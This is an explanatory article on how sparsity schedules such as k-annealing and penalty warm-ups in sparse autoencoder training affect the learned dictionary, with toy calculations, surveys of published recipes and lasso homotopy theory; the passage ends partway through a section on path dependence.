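# Sparsity schedules in sparse autoencoder training and their effect on the features learned

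## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does its sparsity setting control?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from the data. Any model of this kind is called a sparse coder. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, use the dictionary as a list of candidate concepts that the larger model may represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1990s research that broke natural images into basic signals and compared these with the activity of cells in the visual cortex.

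The sparsity setting controls how many dictionary entries are active on each input. Many training recipes start with many entries active and tighten the setting towards a target as training goes on. A rule that changes the setting during training is called a sparsity schedule, and one that tightens it in this way has a dense start. Fixed sparsity uses the final setting from the first step. For anyone who wants to interpret the dictionary, it matters whether the two approaches produce different ones.

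### Why not read the neurons?

An activation is the list of numbers that some part of a network produces for one token (a word or piece of a word). In many layers each number belongs to one neuron. Interpreting the list one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and knowing that such a neuron is active then tells a reader very little. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

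The usual explanation is superposition. A feature, meaning a property that the network represents, need not have a neuron to itself; it can have a direction that runs across many neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly at right angles. If only a handful of features are present at once, the slight overlaps do little harm. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an illustration: its activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and a few more. In symbols, an activation x is approximately

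x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a direction, each z is the strength of that direction on this input, b is a constant offset, and nearly all of the z's are zero.

With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions reproduce the same x. Requiring a combination to have few terms, with zeros for the rest, narrows the choice. Finding the best such combination is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case, so an SAE estimates one in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues accepted this weaker method because it scales to billions of data points and because a stronger one might find features that the network itself cannot access.

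This account rests on the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in superposition. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things for reasons other than superposition, and that some of what networks represent does not correspond to straight directions. Nobody has the true list of features for a real language model, so much of the evidence about SAEs comes from synthetic data, where the experimenter chooses the features and can check whether the SAE recovers them.

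### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of weights, b and c are offsets (biases), and σ is a function that sets some of the scores to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Each latent has one row of E, which determines when it is active, and one column of D, which is the direction it contributes when active. Together, the columns of D form the dictionary. Latents are part of the SAE and features are part of the network being studied, so a latent may not match any feature, and researchers inspect it to find out whether it does. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in the activations. Bricken and colleagues worked with activations of 512 numbers and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

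Training adjusts all the weights to make the loss small. In its general form the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Some training methods drop the penalty and enforce sparsity through σ instead. Some add a third term to keep latents in use.

Suppose a toy sparse autoencoder has two input dimensions, three latents and zero biases. Its dictionary directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. The encoder uses the same three directions, which is how Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) initialise theirs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. For the input x = (1.3, 1.5), the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets scores of 1.3, 1.5 and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98. If σ keeps only the largest score,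 the code is z = (0, 0, 1.98), and the decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58). The squared error is about 0.02.

Allowing a second active latent makes the code less sparse but could reduce the error to zero, since 0.175 times the first direction plus 1.875 times the third gives (1.3, 1.5) exactly. The encoder above would not produce these values, however. If σ let all three scores through, the decoder would return about (2.49, 3.08), nearly double the input, because the directions overlap and the sum counts the same part of x more than once. Weights that suit one active latent do not suit three, so if a schedule changes the number of active latents halfway through training, the weights have to change too.

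### Four ways to impose sparsity

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input. Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly, because a small change to a weight almost always leaves the number of active latents unchanged. The common training methods get around this problem in different ways.

The oldest of the four methods in SAE work penalises the sum of the activations, known as the L1 norm, instead of the number that are nonzero. Here σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ). The experimenter chooses λ, and L0 is a result of training. An SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or turning off any latents by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues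 (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that the typical way to prevent this is to hold the decoder directions to length one.

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. It charges for size as well as for presence, so it makes activations too small even when the right latents are active. The blog post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* works through the simplest case. There is one feature, the input is 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and the decoder weight is 1. If the latent outputs a when the feature is present, the loss on those inputs is

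(1 − a)² + λa

and this is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2, not at 1. With λ = 0.2 the latent reports 0.9. How often the feature occurs makes no difference, because frequency multiplies both terms alike. By the same calculation a feature of strength g comes out as g − λ/2, and one weaker than λ/2 disappears altogether. Statisticians know the effect from the lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty. The post also reports measurements on Pythia-70m, a small language model: in every layer but the last, reconstructions had on average less than 90% of the length of the original activations. The simple formula was only partly right there, since frequent features did turn out to need a different correction from rare ones.

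TopK removes the penalty. It keeps the k largest scores on each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error. The toy case above was TopK with k = 1. The experimenter sets k, and L0 equals k on essentially every input. The only exceptions would be inputs with fewer than k positive scores, which Gao and colleagues found to be rare at reasonable values of k. TopK eliminates this source of shrinkage because its loss doesn't favor small activations.

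A fixed quota is a little rigid, since some tokens carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the quota to a whole batch of n inputs and keeps the n × k largest scores. If we add a second input, (0.5, 0), to the toy case, its scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.3. With k = 1, the batch keeps two scores, and the largest two, 1.98 and 1.5, both belong to the first input. The first input gets two active latents and the second gets none, so L0 is still 1. In a trained SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. After training, they replace the quota with a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest scores kept in multiple batches, so that the code for an input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch.

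JumpReLU, the method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives every latent its own threshold θ. Scores above θ pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. In the toy case, a threshold of 1.8 would leave the third latent at its full 1.98. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −1.5 would also set the other two latents to zero, but it would reduce the third to 0.48. The JumpReLU loss is ‖x − x̂‖² plus λ times the number of active latents, so it penalizes L0 directly. On a single input, a tiny change in θ doesn't change the loss, so θ gets no gradient. The average loss over the data does change, because some scores always lie close to the threshold, and training estimates the gradient from those scores alone. In effect, θ rises when the activations just above it reduce the reconstruction error by less than λ, and falls when they reduce it by more.

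| Method | Which scores survive | The experimenter sets | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | All positive ones | λ | A result of training |
| TopK | The k largest on each input | k | k on each input |
| BatchTopK | The n × k largest in a batch of n inputs | k | k on average, different from input to input |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | λ | A result of training |

The methods also differ in which parameters the sparsity setting affects directly. An L1 penalty directly affects the encoder weights. In JumpReLU, the penalty on the number of active latents changes only the thresholds, and TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty. In these three methods, the encoder and decoder weights are therefore trained only on the reconstruction error. Sparsity still affects those weights indirectly, because only the latents active on a given input receive a gradient from it.

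Two training runs that finish at the same λ can have different L0, because L0 also depends on the final weights and thresholds, which the schedule may have influenced. TopK avoids this problem, since two runs that finish at k = 32 have the same L0 by construction. The λ needed to reach a given L0 also varies between models. To match 16, 32 and 64 active latents with JumpReLU, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Researchers comparing schedules under a penalty therefore have to check the L0 that each run reached and, if necessary, retune λ until the values match. Otherwise they may attribute to the schedule what is only a difference in sparsity.

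### What can go wrong in a dictionary

Four patterns come up again and again in work on SAEs, and a schedule could plausibly affect each of them.

A dead latent is one that has stopped activating, so its place in the dictionary is wasted. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead when it has not activated for 10 million tokens. For example, a latent might activate on Korean text early in training and then never activate again, even though the training data still includes Korean text.

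Splitting happens when a larger dictionary uses several latents for a concept that a smaller one covered with a single latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting is not necessarily a defect, as long as the new latents are easy to recognise.

Absorption is a worse problem, because the latents look fine. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. Anyone who relies on the "starts with S" latent to detect words that start with S will miss "short" without warning.

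In feature mixing, the direction of one latent contains parts of several correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for "French poetry" might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

Absorption and mixing are easy to confuse but have different causes. Absorption is caused by the pressure to use few latents, and it occurs when two features each have their own latent and one feature implies the other. Mixing can occur between features that are merely correlated, when the SAE lacks the capacity to represent them separately. If the dictionary is too small or too few latents may be active at once, a blend of the features can give a lower reconstruction error than a clean direction would. Since a schedule changes the strength of the sparsity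 pressure over training, it could in principle reduce one of these problems while leaving the other unchanged or making the other worse.

### The question, stated exactly

Take two SAEs of the same type and size, trained on the same activations, that end at the same L0. One had a dense start. The other trained at fixed sparsity. They could differ in any of the following:

- the directions in the dictionary, including how much mixing they contain
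- the number of dead latents
- how often absorption occurs
- the reconstruction error
- the number of training steps needed to get there

A sparsity schedule is certain to change the dictionary somewhat, because even two runs at fixed sparsity learn different dictionaries if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute this disagreement to the loss having many local optima. The random seed determines the starting weights, so changing it gives a natural baseline for judging a schedule. At the same final sparsity, a schedule is cosmetic if it changes the dictionary no more than a change of seed does. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that when two types of SAE differ less than two seeds do, nobody can confidently attribute the difference to the type. They add that few published comparisons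 have dealt with this rigorously.

Comparing two dictionaries requires matching their latents, because the order of latents is arbitrary and latent 17 in one run has no connection to latent 17 in another. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs one to one so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. A latent counts as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder columns give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The baseline is the fraction of latents shared between two fixed-sparsity runs with different seeds. If a dense-start run shares the same fraction with a fixed-sparsity run, then by this measure the schedule changes the learned features no more than a new seed does.

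An overall share can hide which latents were lost, though. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) train 96 SAEs that differ only in their seed, pick one, and record for each of its latents the fraction of the other runs that contain a close match, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. This separates the latents that return under nearly every seed from those that hardly ever do. If a dense start lost even a few dozen of the latents that nearly always return, that would be a substantive change, however ordinary its overall share looked, because a new seed would almost never lose them. A latent without a match is weaker evidence of change than it seems, because a second run may cover the same region of activation space with a different set of directions.

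Dead latents and absorption can be compared numerically. Suppose three seeds at fixed sparsity leave 8%, 9% and 10% of latents dead, and three seeds with a dense start leave 3%, 4% and 5%. The schedule then has an effect that changing the seed does not, even if the surviving latents still match equally well. With only one run of each, a difference between 9% and 4% would be hard to interpret, because we wouldn't know how much these figures vary by chance.

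Reconstruction error and training speed should be considered separately from the learned features, because neither is a property of the dictionary. If two dictionaries have different reconstruction error at equal L0, that is a reason to check whether their feature directions differ. Lower error does not guarantee truer features, however, because mixing features can also lower it. A schedule that doesn't change the learned features may still be useful if it reaches an equivalent dictionary in half the training steps.

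## What kinds of sparsity schedule are used, and why were they introduced?

Most sparsity schedules either raise the weight of a penalty from zero or lower k. Researchers introduced them mainly to make training work, either by giving every latent a chance to learn something or by keeping the network from getting stuck early on. The researchers who used the recipes below rarely claimed that a schedule leads to truer features, and their descriptions of the schedules include no measured comparison with fixed sparsity.

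### What a schedule can change

A linear penalty ramp, often called a warm-up, sets the penalty weight at training step t to

λ(t) = λ_final × min(1, t/T)

where a step is one update of the weights and T is the length of the ramp. After step T the weight stays at λ_final. Linear k-annealing runs in the other direction:

k(t) = k_start − (k_start − k_final) × min(1, t/T)

with the result rounded to a whole number. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a schedule of this kind that starts at k = 100 and reaches k = 15 halfway through training. Their unsupervised runs on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, lasted 5,000 epochs, or passes through the data. With T = 2,500 epochs, k would be 83 after 500 epochs, 49 after 1,500 and 32 after 2,000, and it would stay at 15 from epoch 2,500 onwards.

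Other schedules change the sparsity target, the shape of the penalty, or how sharply latents are selected. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a JumpReLU penalty of λ(L0/L0_target − 1)², which pulls the number of active latents towards a chosen target, and a schedule can lower that target over time. P-annealing changes the penalty from the sum of the activations towards a count of active latents. A schedule can also make selection sharper during training, so that latents near the cutoff count partially at first but later count either fully or not at all.

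The effect of a dense start depends on the method, because a penalty takes time to reduce the number of active latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal research notes from its interpretability team, gives a recipe for SAEs with an L1 penalty in which the encoder directions start out random and the encoder biases start at zero. A random direction has a positive dot product with any given input half the time, so in an SAE with 131,072 latents, about 65,000 are active on each input at the first step, whatever λ is. Such an SAE has a short dense phase even with λ fixed from the beginning, and a warm-up prolongs it. A TopK SAE with k fixed at 32 has no dense phase. We should therefore expect a schedule to matter more for TopK than for a penalty, other things being equal.

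### Lowering k so that every latent gets trained

Makhzani and Frey argue that if k is 15 from the beginning, training may greedily assign single hidden units to groups of images in the first few epochs, much as k-means assigns data points to clusters. Only the selected units get a gradient, so those selected early improve and keep being selected, while the others never change. Starting at k = 100 gives every unit a significant chance of selection, so all of them get some training before k is lowered.

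They describe this as an issue that "might arise" and do not count the units that a fixed k of 15 leaves dead. They do show that k affects what the units learn. On MNIST, the features are very local at k = 100, and the strokes are longer at k = 40. A run that goes from 100 to 15 therefore first learns small pieces of digits and later has to rework them into larger ones. The argument about dead units does not establish whether the reworked dictionary differs from the one that training at a fixed k of 15 would have produced.

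Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama (2023), in *Sparling*, met a different obstacle in a network that was not an autoencoder. They forced one of the network's middle layers to be extremely sparse, hoping that it would represent the intermediate concepts in a task. In one task, the input is a noisy picture of three to six digits in a rough circle, and the correct output lists the digits counterclockwise from the smallest. The ideal middle layer marks only each digit's position and identity. With 100 × 100 positions, ten kinds of digit and an average of 4.5 digits per picture, only 0.0045% of the layer's entries should be active. When the researchers required extreme sparsity from the start, the network got stuck in a local minimum, which they attributed to a lack of learning signal.

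Their schedule has no fixed length because each cut in density depends on the network's accuracy. After every 200,000 training examples, they test the network on held-out data. If its accuracy exceeds a target, they multiply the permitted density by 0.75 and reset the target to the accuracy just reached. The target then falls by two percentage points between checks, so the density is eventually cut again even if the network can't quite regain its earlier accuracy. Reducing the density from 100% to 0.0045% would take 35 cuts.

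Gupta and colleagues say in one sentence, without supporting data, that imposing sparsity immediately failed. They do plot errors against density during training. As the density falls, the network makes more mistakes on the task but becomes much less likely to confuse one kind of digit with another in its middle layer. Confusion is often substantially higher at only two or three times the final density. This is good evidence that the final density matters, but it doesn't show what the gradual tightening contributed, because every point on the curve comes from a run that used it.

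In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) applied k-annealing to a language model on a large scale. They trained 256 sparse coders on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Over the first 10% of training steps, they lowered k from D, the width of the model's activations (4,096), to 50. The dictionaries have 32,768 or 131,072 latents, so k starts at 1/8 of the latents in the smaller dictionaries and 1/32 in the larger ones.

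A linear ramp over such a wide range spends almost no time near its target. Suppose the whole run takes 100,000 steps, so that the ramp takes 10,000:

| Step | k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 |
| 5,000 | 2,073 |
| 9,000 | 455 |
| 9,900 | 90 |
| 10,000 and after | 50 |

k falls below 100, twice its final value, only in the last 124 steps or so of the ramp. If k shrank by a constant factor at each step instead, as the density in *Sparling* does at each cut, the SAE would spend about 1,570 steps between 100 and 50. Two recipes can both go by the name of k-annealing and still give the latents very different amounts of practice at moderate sparsity.

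He and colleagues write that the schedule improves convergence by letting the SAE adjust more smoothly to sparse activations. They observed that with k fixed at 50, some latents did not activate until halfway through training. These latents started late but were not dead, and they might have caught up in the remaining half of the run. He and colleagues also say that dead latents were rarely an issue in their SAEs, even without an extra loss term to revive them, but all of the released SAEs were trained with the schedule. The main text does not report an otherwise identical run without it. The claim about convergence is plausible, but this evidence doesn't show how large the benefit is or whether the final latents differ.

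### Warming up a penalty

Researchers seem to have adopted penalty warm-ups more by copying earlier recipes than because of arguments for them. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe raises the penalty coefficient λ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, so with the suggested 200,000 steps, the warm-up length T is 10,000 steps. The penalty is a modified L1 that multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, so the directions no longer have to be held to length one.

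Anthropic gives no reason for the ramp in its April notes, but a likely one appears in the team's February 2024 notes in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team had found a cluster of latents that hardly ever activate. It blamed the L1 penalty for "killing off features before they find a useful direction", and called this a constant struggle. Starting with no penalty is an obvious response to this problem.

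In April, the team reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, whereas the setup of Bricken and colleagues had often produced many dead latents in large dictionaries. This difference can't be attributed to the ramp, because the team had also changed the penalty and the constraint on the decoder, among other things. They considered the new penalty the most important change. They generally adopted a change if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or if it simplified the setup at roughly equal loss, but they say they did not test every decision separately.

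In some cases described in the same notes, training for twice as long with half as many latents reduced L0 by 30% but changed the reconstruction error and the L1 by less than 1%.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) extends the ramp to the whole training run, raising λ linearly from zero at the first step to its final value at the last. The SAE is a JumpReLU with a new penalty, λ times the sum of tanh(4a) over the latents, where a is a latent's activation times the length of its decoder direction. A latent's penalty is 0.96λ when a is 0.5 and almost exactly λ when a is 5, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of active latents. Unlike Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Anthropic uses the estimated gradient at the threshold to train all the weights, not only the thresholds.

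Under this schedule, λ is still climbing from 80% to 100% of its final value during the last 20% of the run, while the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls linearly to zero. The weights have stopped moving by the time the penalty reaches full strength, so the SAE effectively never trains at the final value of λ. After a 5% warm-up, by contrast, later training has plenty of time to undo the effects of the dense phase. If starting dense does have a lasting effect on the dictionary, it should be easier to find in SAEs trained with the longer ramp.

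Anthropic again gives no reason for the ramp and says it has not "extensively ablated" its decisions. It sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input at the start of training, which it considers important for avoiding dead latents. It also applies a small penalty to latents that don't activate, which it found extremely helpful for the same purpose. A fair test of the ramp would have to keep the initial biases and the penalty fixed.

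The blog post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* recommends the recipe to people who have given up on JumpReLU, but notes that it came without sample code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. SAELens, a software library for training SAEs, now supports the recipe, which makes the full-length ramp easy to adopt. There is still no published account of how the ramp affects the result.

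Researchers at Google have used fixed-length warm-ups. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, citing Anthropic's April recipe, raised λ over the first 10,000 steps, or about 40 million tokens, which was 2% of training in their 2-billion-token runs. They didn't use a warm-up for TopK, which has no λ. They designed their comparison of JumpReLU with TopK to test the activation function, but it can't separate the effect of the activation function from that of the warm-up.

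In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use a warm-up five times as long, 50,000 steps, for a large collection of JumpReLU SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 3 models. Their penalty grows with the squared distance between the L0 and a target, so the warm-up strengthens the penalty while the target stays fixed. They don't explain why they chose this length or report a run without the warm-up.

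For sparse coders that cover several layers of a model at once, McDougall and colleagues lower the L0 target during training. Training these coders from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they assemble each one from latents of SAEs already trained on single layers. Together those latents are active more often than the final target allows, so they start with a high target, based on the sum of the latents' L0 values in the original SAEs, and lower it over 50,000 steps to keep training stable. In one such coder, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values at the end of training. The schedule's role here is to protect an existing dictionary rather than to help random latents find their first features. The similarity is some evidence that a starting dictionary can survive a gradual tightening, but without a run that used the final target from the start, we can't say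 that the gradual schedule preserved it.

### Training at several sparsities at once

A schedule exposes the SAE to different sparsities one after another. An alternative is to train on all of them at every step. Multi-TopK, a variant of TopK from Gao and colleagues, does this by adding up reconstruction losses at more than one value of k. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, take the idea further with HierarchicalTopK, whose loss is the average

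(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K)/K

where L_j is the squared error when only the j largest activations contribute to the reconstruction.

The toy SAE from the previous section illustrates this requirement. Reconstructing the input (1.3, 1.5) from the largest activation alone gave a squared error of 0.02. Adding the second-largest raises the error to 2.52, and adding the third raises it to 3.92, because the directions overlap. TopK with k = 1 counts only the first error, so training would change these weights very little. HierarchicalTopK uses the average of all three errors, which is 2.15, so training would keep changing the weights until each additional latent corrected the error left by the earlier ones.

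Balagansky and colleagues trained one such SAE with K = 128 and 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and compared it with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at k = 32, 64 and 128. The single SAE reconstructed activations at least as well as the separate ones at all three sparsities, and each training step took about as long as with ordinary TopK. Computing the loss at only every eighth value of j made no visible difference, but computing it at every 64th made reconstruction clearly worse below 128 active latents.

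They also reduced k on trained SAEs without training them further. When k dropped from 128 to 32, many latents in the ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs activated on fewer than one token in 100,000. HierarchicalTopK kept significantly more latents active. A k-annealed SAE goes through similar cuts, but in smaller steps and with a chance to adapt after each one.

These results compare training at many sparsities with training at one, which doesn't really test whether schedules help. K-annealing ends with the same loss as a fixed-k run, so any lasting difference in the dictionary must come from the route training took. HierarchicalTopK, however, keeps all its sparsities in the loss throughout training. Its dictionary could differ from a fixed-k dictionary simply because it optimizes a different objective, even if the route had no effect.

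### The recipes side by side

| Recipe | Quantity changed | Length | Stated reason | Evidence given for the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makhzani and Frey | k, from 100 to 15 | First half of the epochs | A low k early on can leave units untrained | An argument, no comparison |
| Gupta and colleagues | Density, multiplied by 0.75 at each cut | Depends on accuracy | Extreme sparsity from the start gets stuck | Failure without it mentioned, no figures |
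| He and colleagues | k, from 4,096 to 50 | First 10% of steps | Some latents stay inactive until halfway at fixed k | Delay without it mentioned, no figures |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | λ, from 0 | First 5% of steps | None | None |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | λ, from 0 | First 10,000 steps | Anthropic's precedent | None |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | λ, from 0 | Whole run | None | None |
| McDougall and colleagues, single-layer | λ, from 0 | First 50,000 steps | None | None |
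| McDougall and colleagues, multi-layer | Target L0, from a high starting value | 50,000 steps | Stability when starting from trained latents | No comparison |

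## When can the route of training change the final dictionary?

We can answer part of this question without measured comparisons. The schedule cannot affect the final result in some training problems, but it can determine the result in others.

### With a fixed dictionary, every schedule ends at the same code

Suppose we already know the dictionary and only want the codes. With an L1 penalty, this problem is the lasso. In the simplest case there is one latent, its direction has length one, and y is the dot product of that direction with the input. The best activation z minimises

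½(y − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0

The derivative is z − y + λ, so the minimum is at

z = max(y − λ, 0)

(The earlier shrinkage formula had λ/2 in place of λ because its loss had no ½ in front of the squared error.)

This formula depends only on the current λ, so earlier values don't affect the solution. Take y = 1 and a final λ of 0.2. A run with a dense start trains at λ = 0 until it reaches z = 1, then falls to 0.8 once λ rises. A run at fixed sparsity starts at z = 0 and rises to 0.8. If each gradient descent step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, only 0.5% of any difference between the two runs remains 50 steps after λ reaches its final value.

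The same holds with many latents, because the lasso is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. The exception is when several solutions tie for the minimum. *On the LASSO and its Dual* (Osborne, Presnell and Turlach, 2000) shows that the lasso always has a single solution when there are no more directions than dimensions. With more directions there may be several, and any mixture of two solutions is then also a solution. For example, if a dictionary contains the same direction twice, the two latents can split the 0.8 between them in any proportion. Gradient descent from (0, 0) gives (0.4, 0.4), while gradient descent from (1, 0) gives (0.8, 0), so the result depends on the starting point. Such ties are rare. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) reviews results showing that if the directions are drawn from a continuous probability distribution, the solution is unique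 with probability one, however many directions there are. A trained dictionary isn't a random draw, but an exact tie in one would still be a coincidence.

This guarantee assumes that we can choose the code for each input freely, but an SAE has to compute its codes with an encoder. Training a ReLU encoder is not a convex problem, even when the decoder is fixed. The TopK constraint is not convex either, since the average of two codes with k active latents each can have up to 2k active latents.

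### The lasso homotopy runs in the opposite direction

Continuation, or homotopy, means solving a hard problem by solving a sequence of gradually changing problems, each started from the solution to the previous one. Statisticians have used it on the lasso since about 2000, and the method closely resembles a sparsity schedule.

The toy dictionary from the first section shows how it works. Its directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and their dot products with the input (1.3, 1.5) are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. Osborne and colleagues point out that the empty code is a solution as soon as λ reaches the largest of these numbers in size. So we start at λ = 1.98 with nothing active, and lower λ:

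| λ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.28 to 1.98 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 − λ | 1 |
| 0 to 0.28 | 0.175 − 0.625λ | 0 | 1.875 − 0.625λ | 2 |

At λ = 0 the code is (0.175, 0, 1.875), which reconstructs the input exactly. Every activation changes linearly with λ between breakpoints, so an algorithm can jump from one breakpoint to the next.

*Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) describes an efficient way to fit a linear regression. All coefficients start at zero. The method increases the coefficient of the predictor most correlated with the response until a second predictor is equally correlated with the unexplained part of the response. It then moves both coefficients together until a third predictor is equally correlated too, and so on. On ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients, the basic method took ten steps, while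 a related method that moves in tiny increments took 6,000. A small modification gives all the lasso solutions for a problem, with an order of magnitude less computing time than earlier methods.

In *A Proximal-Gradient Homotopy Method for the Sparse Least-Squares Problem*, Xiao and Zhang (2012) multiply λ by a constant factor at each stage instead of tracking the breakpoints. They solve each stage roughly and use the result to start the next one. Their main test problem has 5,000 unknown coefficients, of which 100 are truly nonzero, and only 1,000 measurements. Solving it directly at the target λ of 1 took about 350 slow steps, as the code went from 5,000 nonzero entries to a few hundred, and then about 30 fast ones. The homotopy method started at λ = 483 and multiplied it by 0.7 at each stage until it reached 1. Its codes never had more than 300 nonzero entries. The early stages took one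 to four steps each and the last took 19, for a total of fewer than 90.

Homotopy speeds up convergence by keeping the codes sparse. When few dictionary directions are active, they are close to independent, so any change in their coefficients away from the solution raises the error, and gradient descent converges quickly. When there are more active directions than dimensions, some combinations of coefficient changes leave the error the same, and progress is slow. When Xiao and Zhang raised the number of nonzero coefficients in the true solution to 500, every method slowed down and homotopy helped less.

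These results don't support sparsity schedules that start dense, because lasso homotopy moves in the opposite direction. Homotopy lowers λ and goes from an empty code towards denser ones, while a dense start raises λ, or lowers k, and goes from dense codes towards sparse ones. In Xiao and Zhang's experiment, the direct method, not homotopy, passed through dense codes, and that was the slow part of its run. Homotopy also gains only speed, since the lasso has the same solution by any route.

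Makhzani and Frey start dense so that every latent gets some training. This reason doesn't apply to the lasso, where the dictionary is given, so leaving a direction unused for most of the run does no harm.

### Learning the dictionary as well makes the problem non-convex

An SAE's loss is not convex. For example, if an SAE has one latent for each of two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), swapping the latents gives an equally good SAE. If the loss were convex, averaging the weights of the two SAEs would give one at least as good as either. But in the averaged SAE, both latents have the direction (½, ½), so every reconstruction lies on the diagonal and the SAE can't reconstruct either feature accurately.

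Exchanging latents reorders the dictionary but leaves its features the same. A schedule can change the learned features only if the loss has minima that differ in more than the order of their latents, such as the many local optima to which Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) recasts dictionary learning with an L1 penalty as a problem about how similar the codes of different inputs are to one another. With N inputs and at least N(N + 1)/2 latents, the recast problem is convex and every local minimum is global. A million tokens would require about 500 billion latents, so the result is only of theoretical interest, as Dorrell acknowledges.

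### A small example of path dependence

We can see how a route selects a minimum with a single variable. Let x stand for the dictionary, let s stand for the sparsity setting, and let the loss be

E(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + s·x

The slope of the loss is x³ − x + s, and a minimum is a point where the slope is zero and the curve bends upwards. The only minimum is at x ≈ 1.32 when s = −1, and at x ≈ −1.32 when s = +1. When s = 0 there are two minima with equal loss, at x = 1 and x = −1, with a hump between them at x = 0.

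If we start at s = −1, let x settle, and slowly raise s to 0, the minimum moves from 1.32 to 1 and x moves with it. If we instead start at s = +1 and lower s to 0, x ends at −1. Both runs finish with the same loss function but different values of x, no matter how long we train, which is called path dependence.

It doesn't happen at every final setting. The right-hand minimum disappears when it meets the hump, which happens where the slope and its derivative 3x² − 1 are both zero. That gives x = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 and s = x − x³ ≈ 0.385. By symmetry, the left-hand minimum disappears at s ≈ −0.385. These points are called folds. Here is where slow changes of s end up:

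| Final s | Starting from s = −1 | Starting from s = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 1 | x = −1 |
| 0.3 | x ≈ 0.79 | x ≈ −1.13 |
| 0.5 | x ≈ −1.19 | x ≈ −1.19 |

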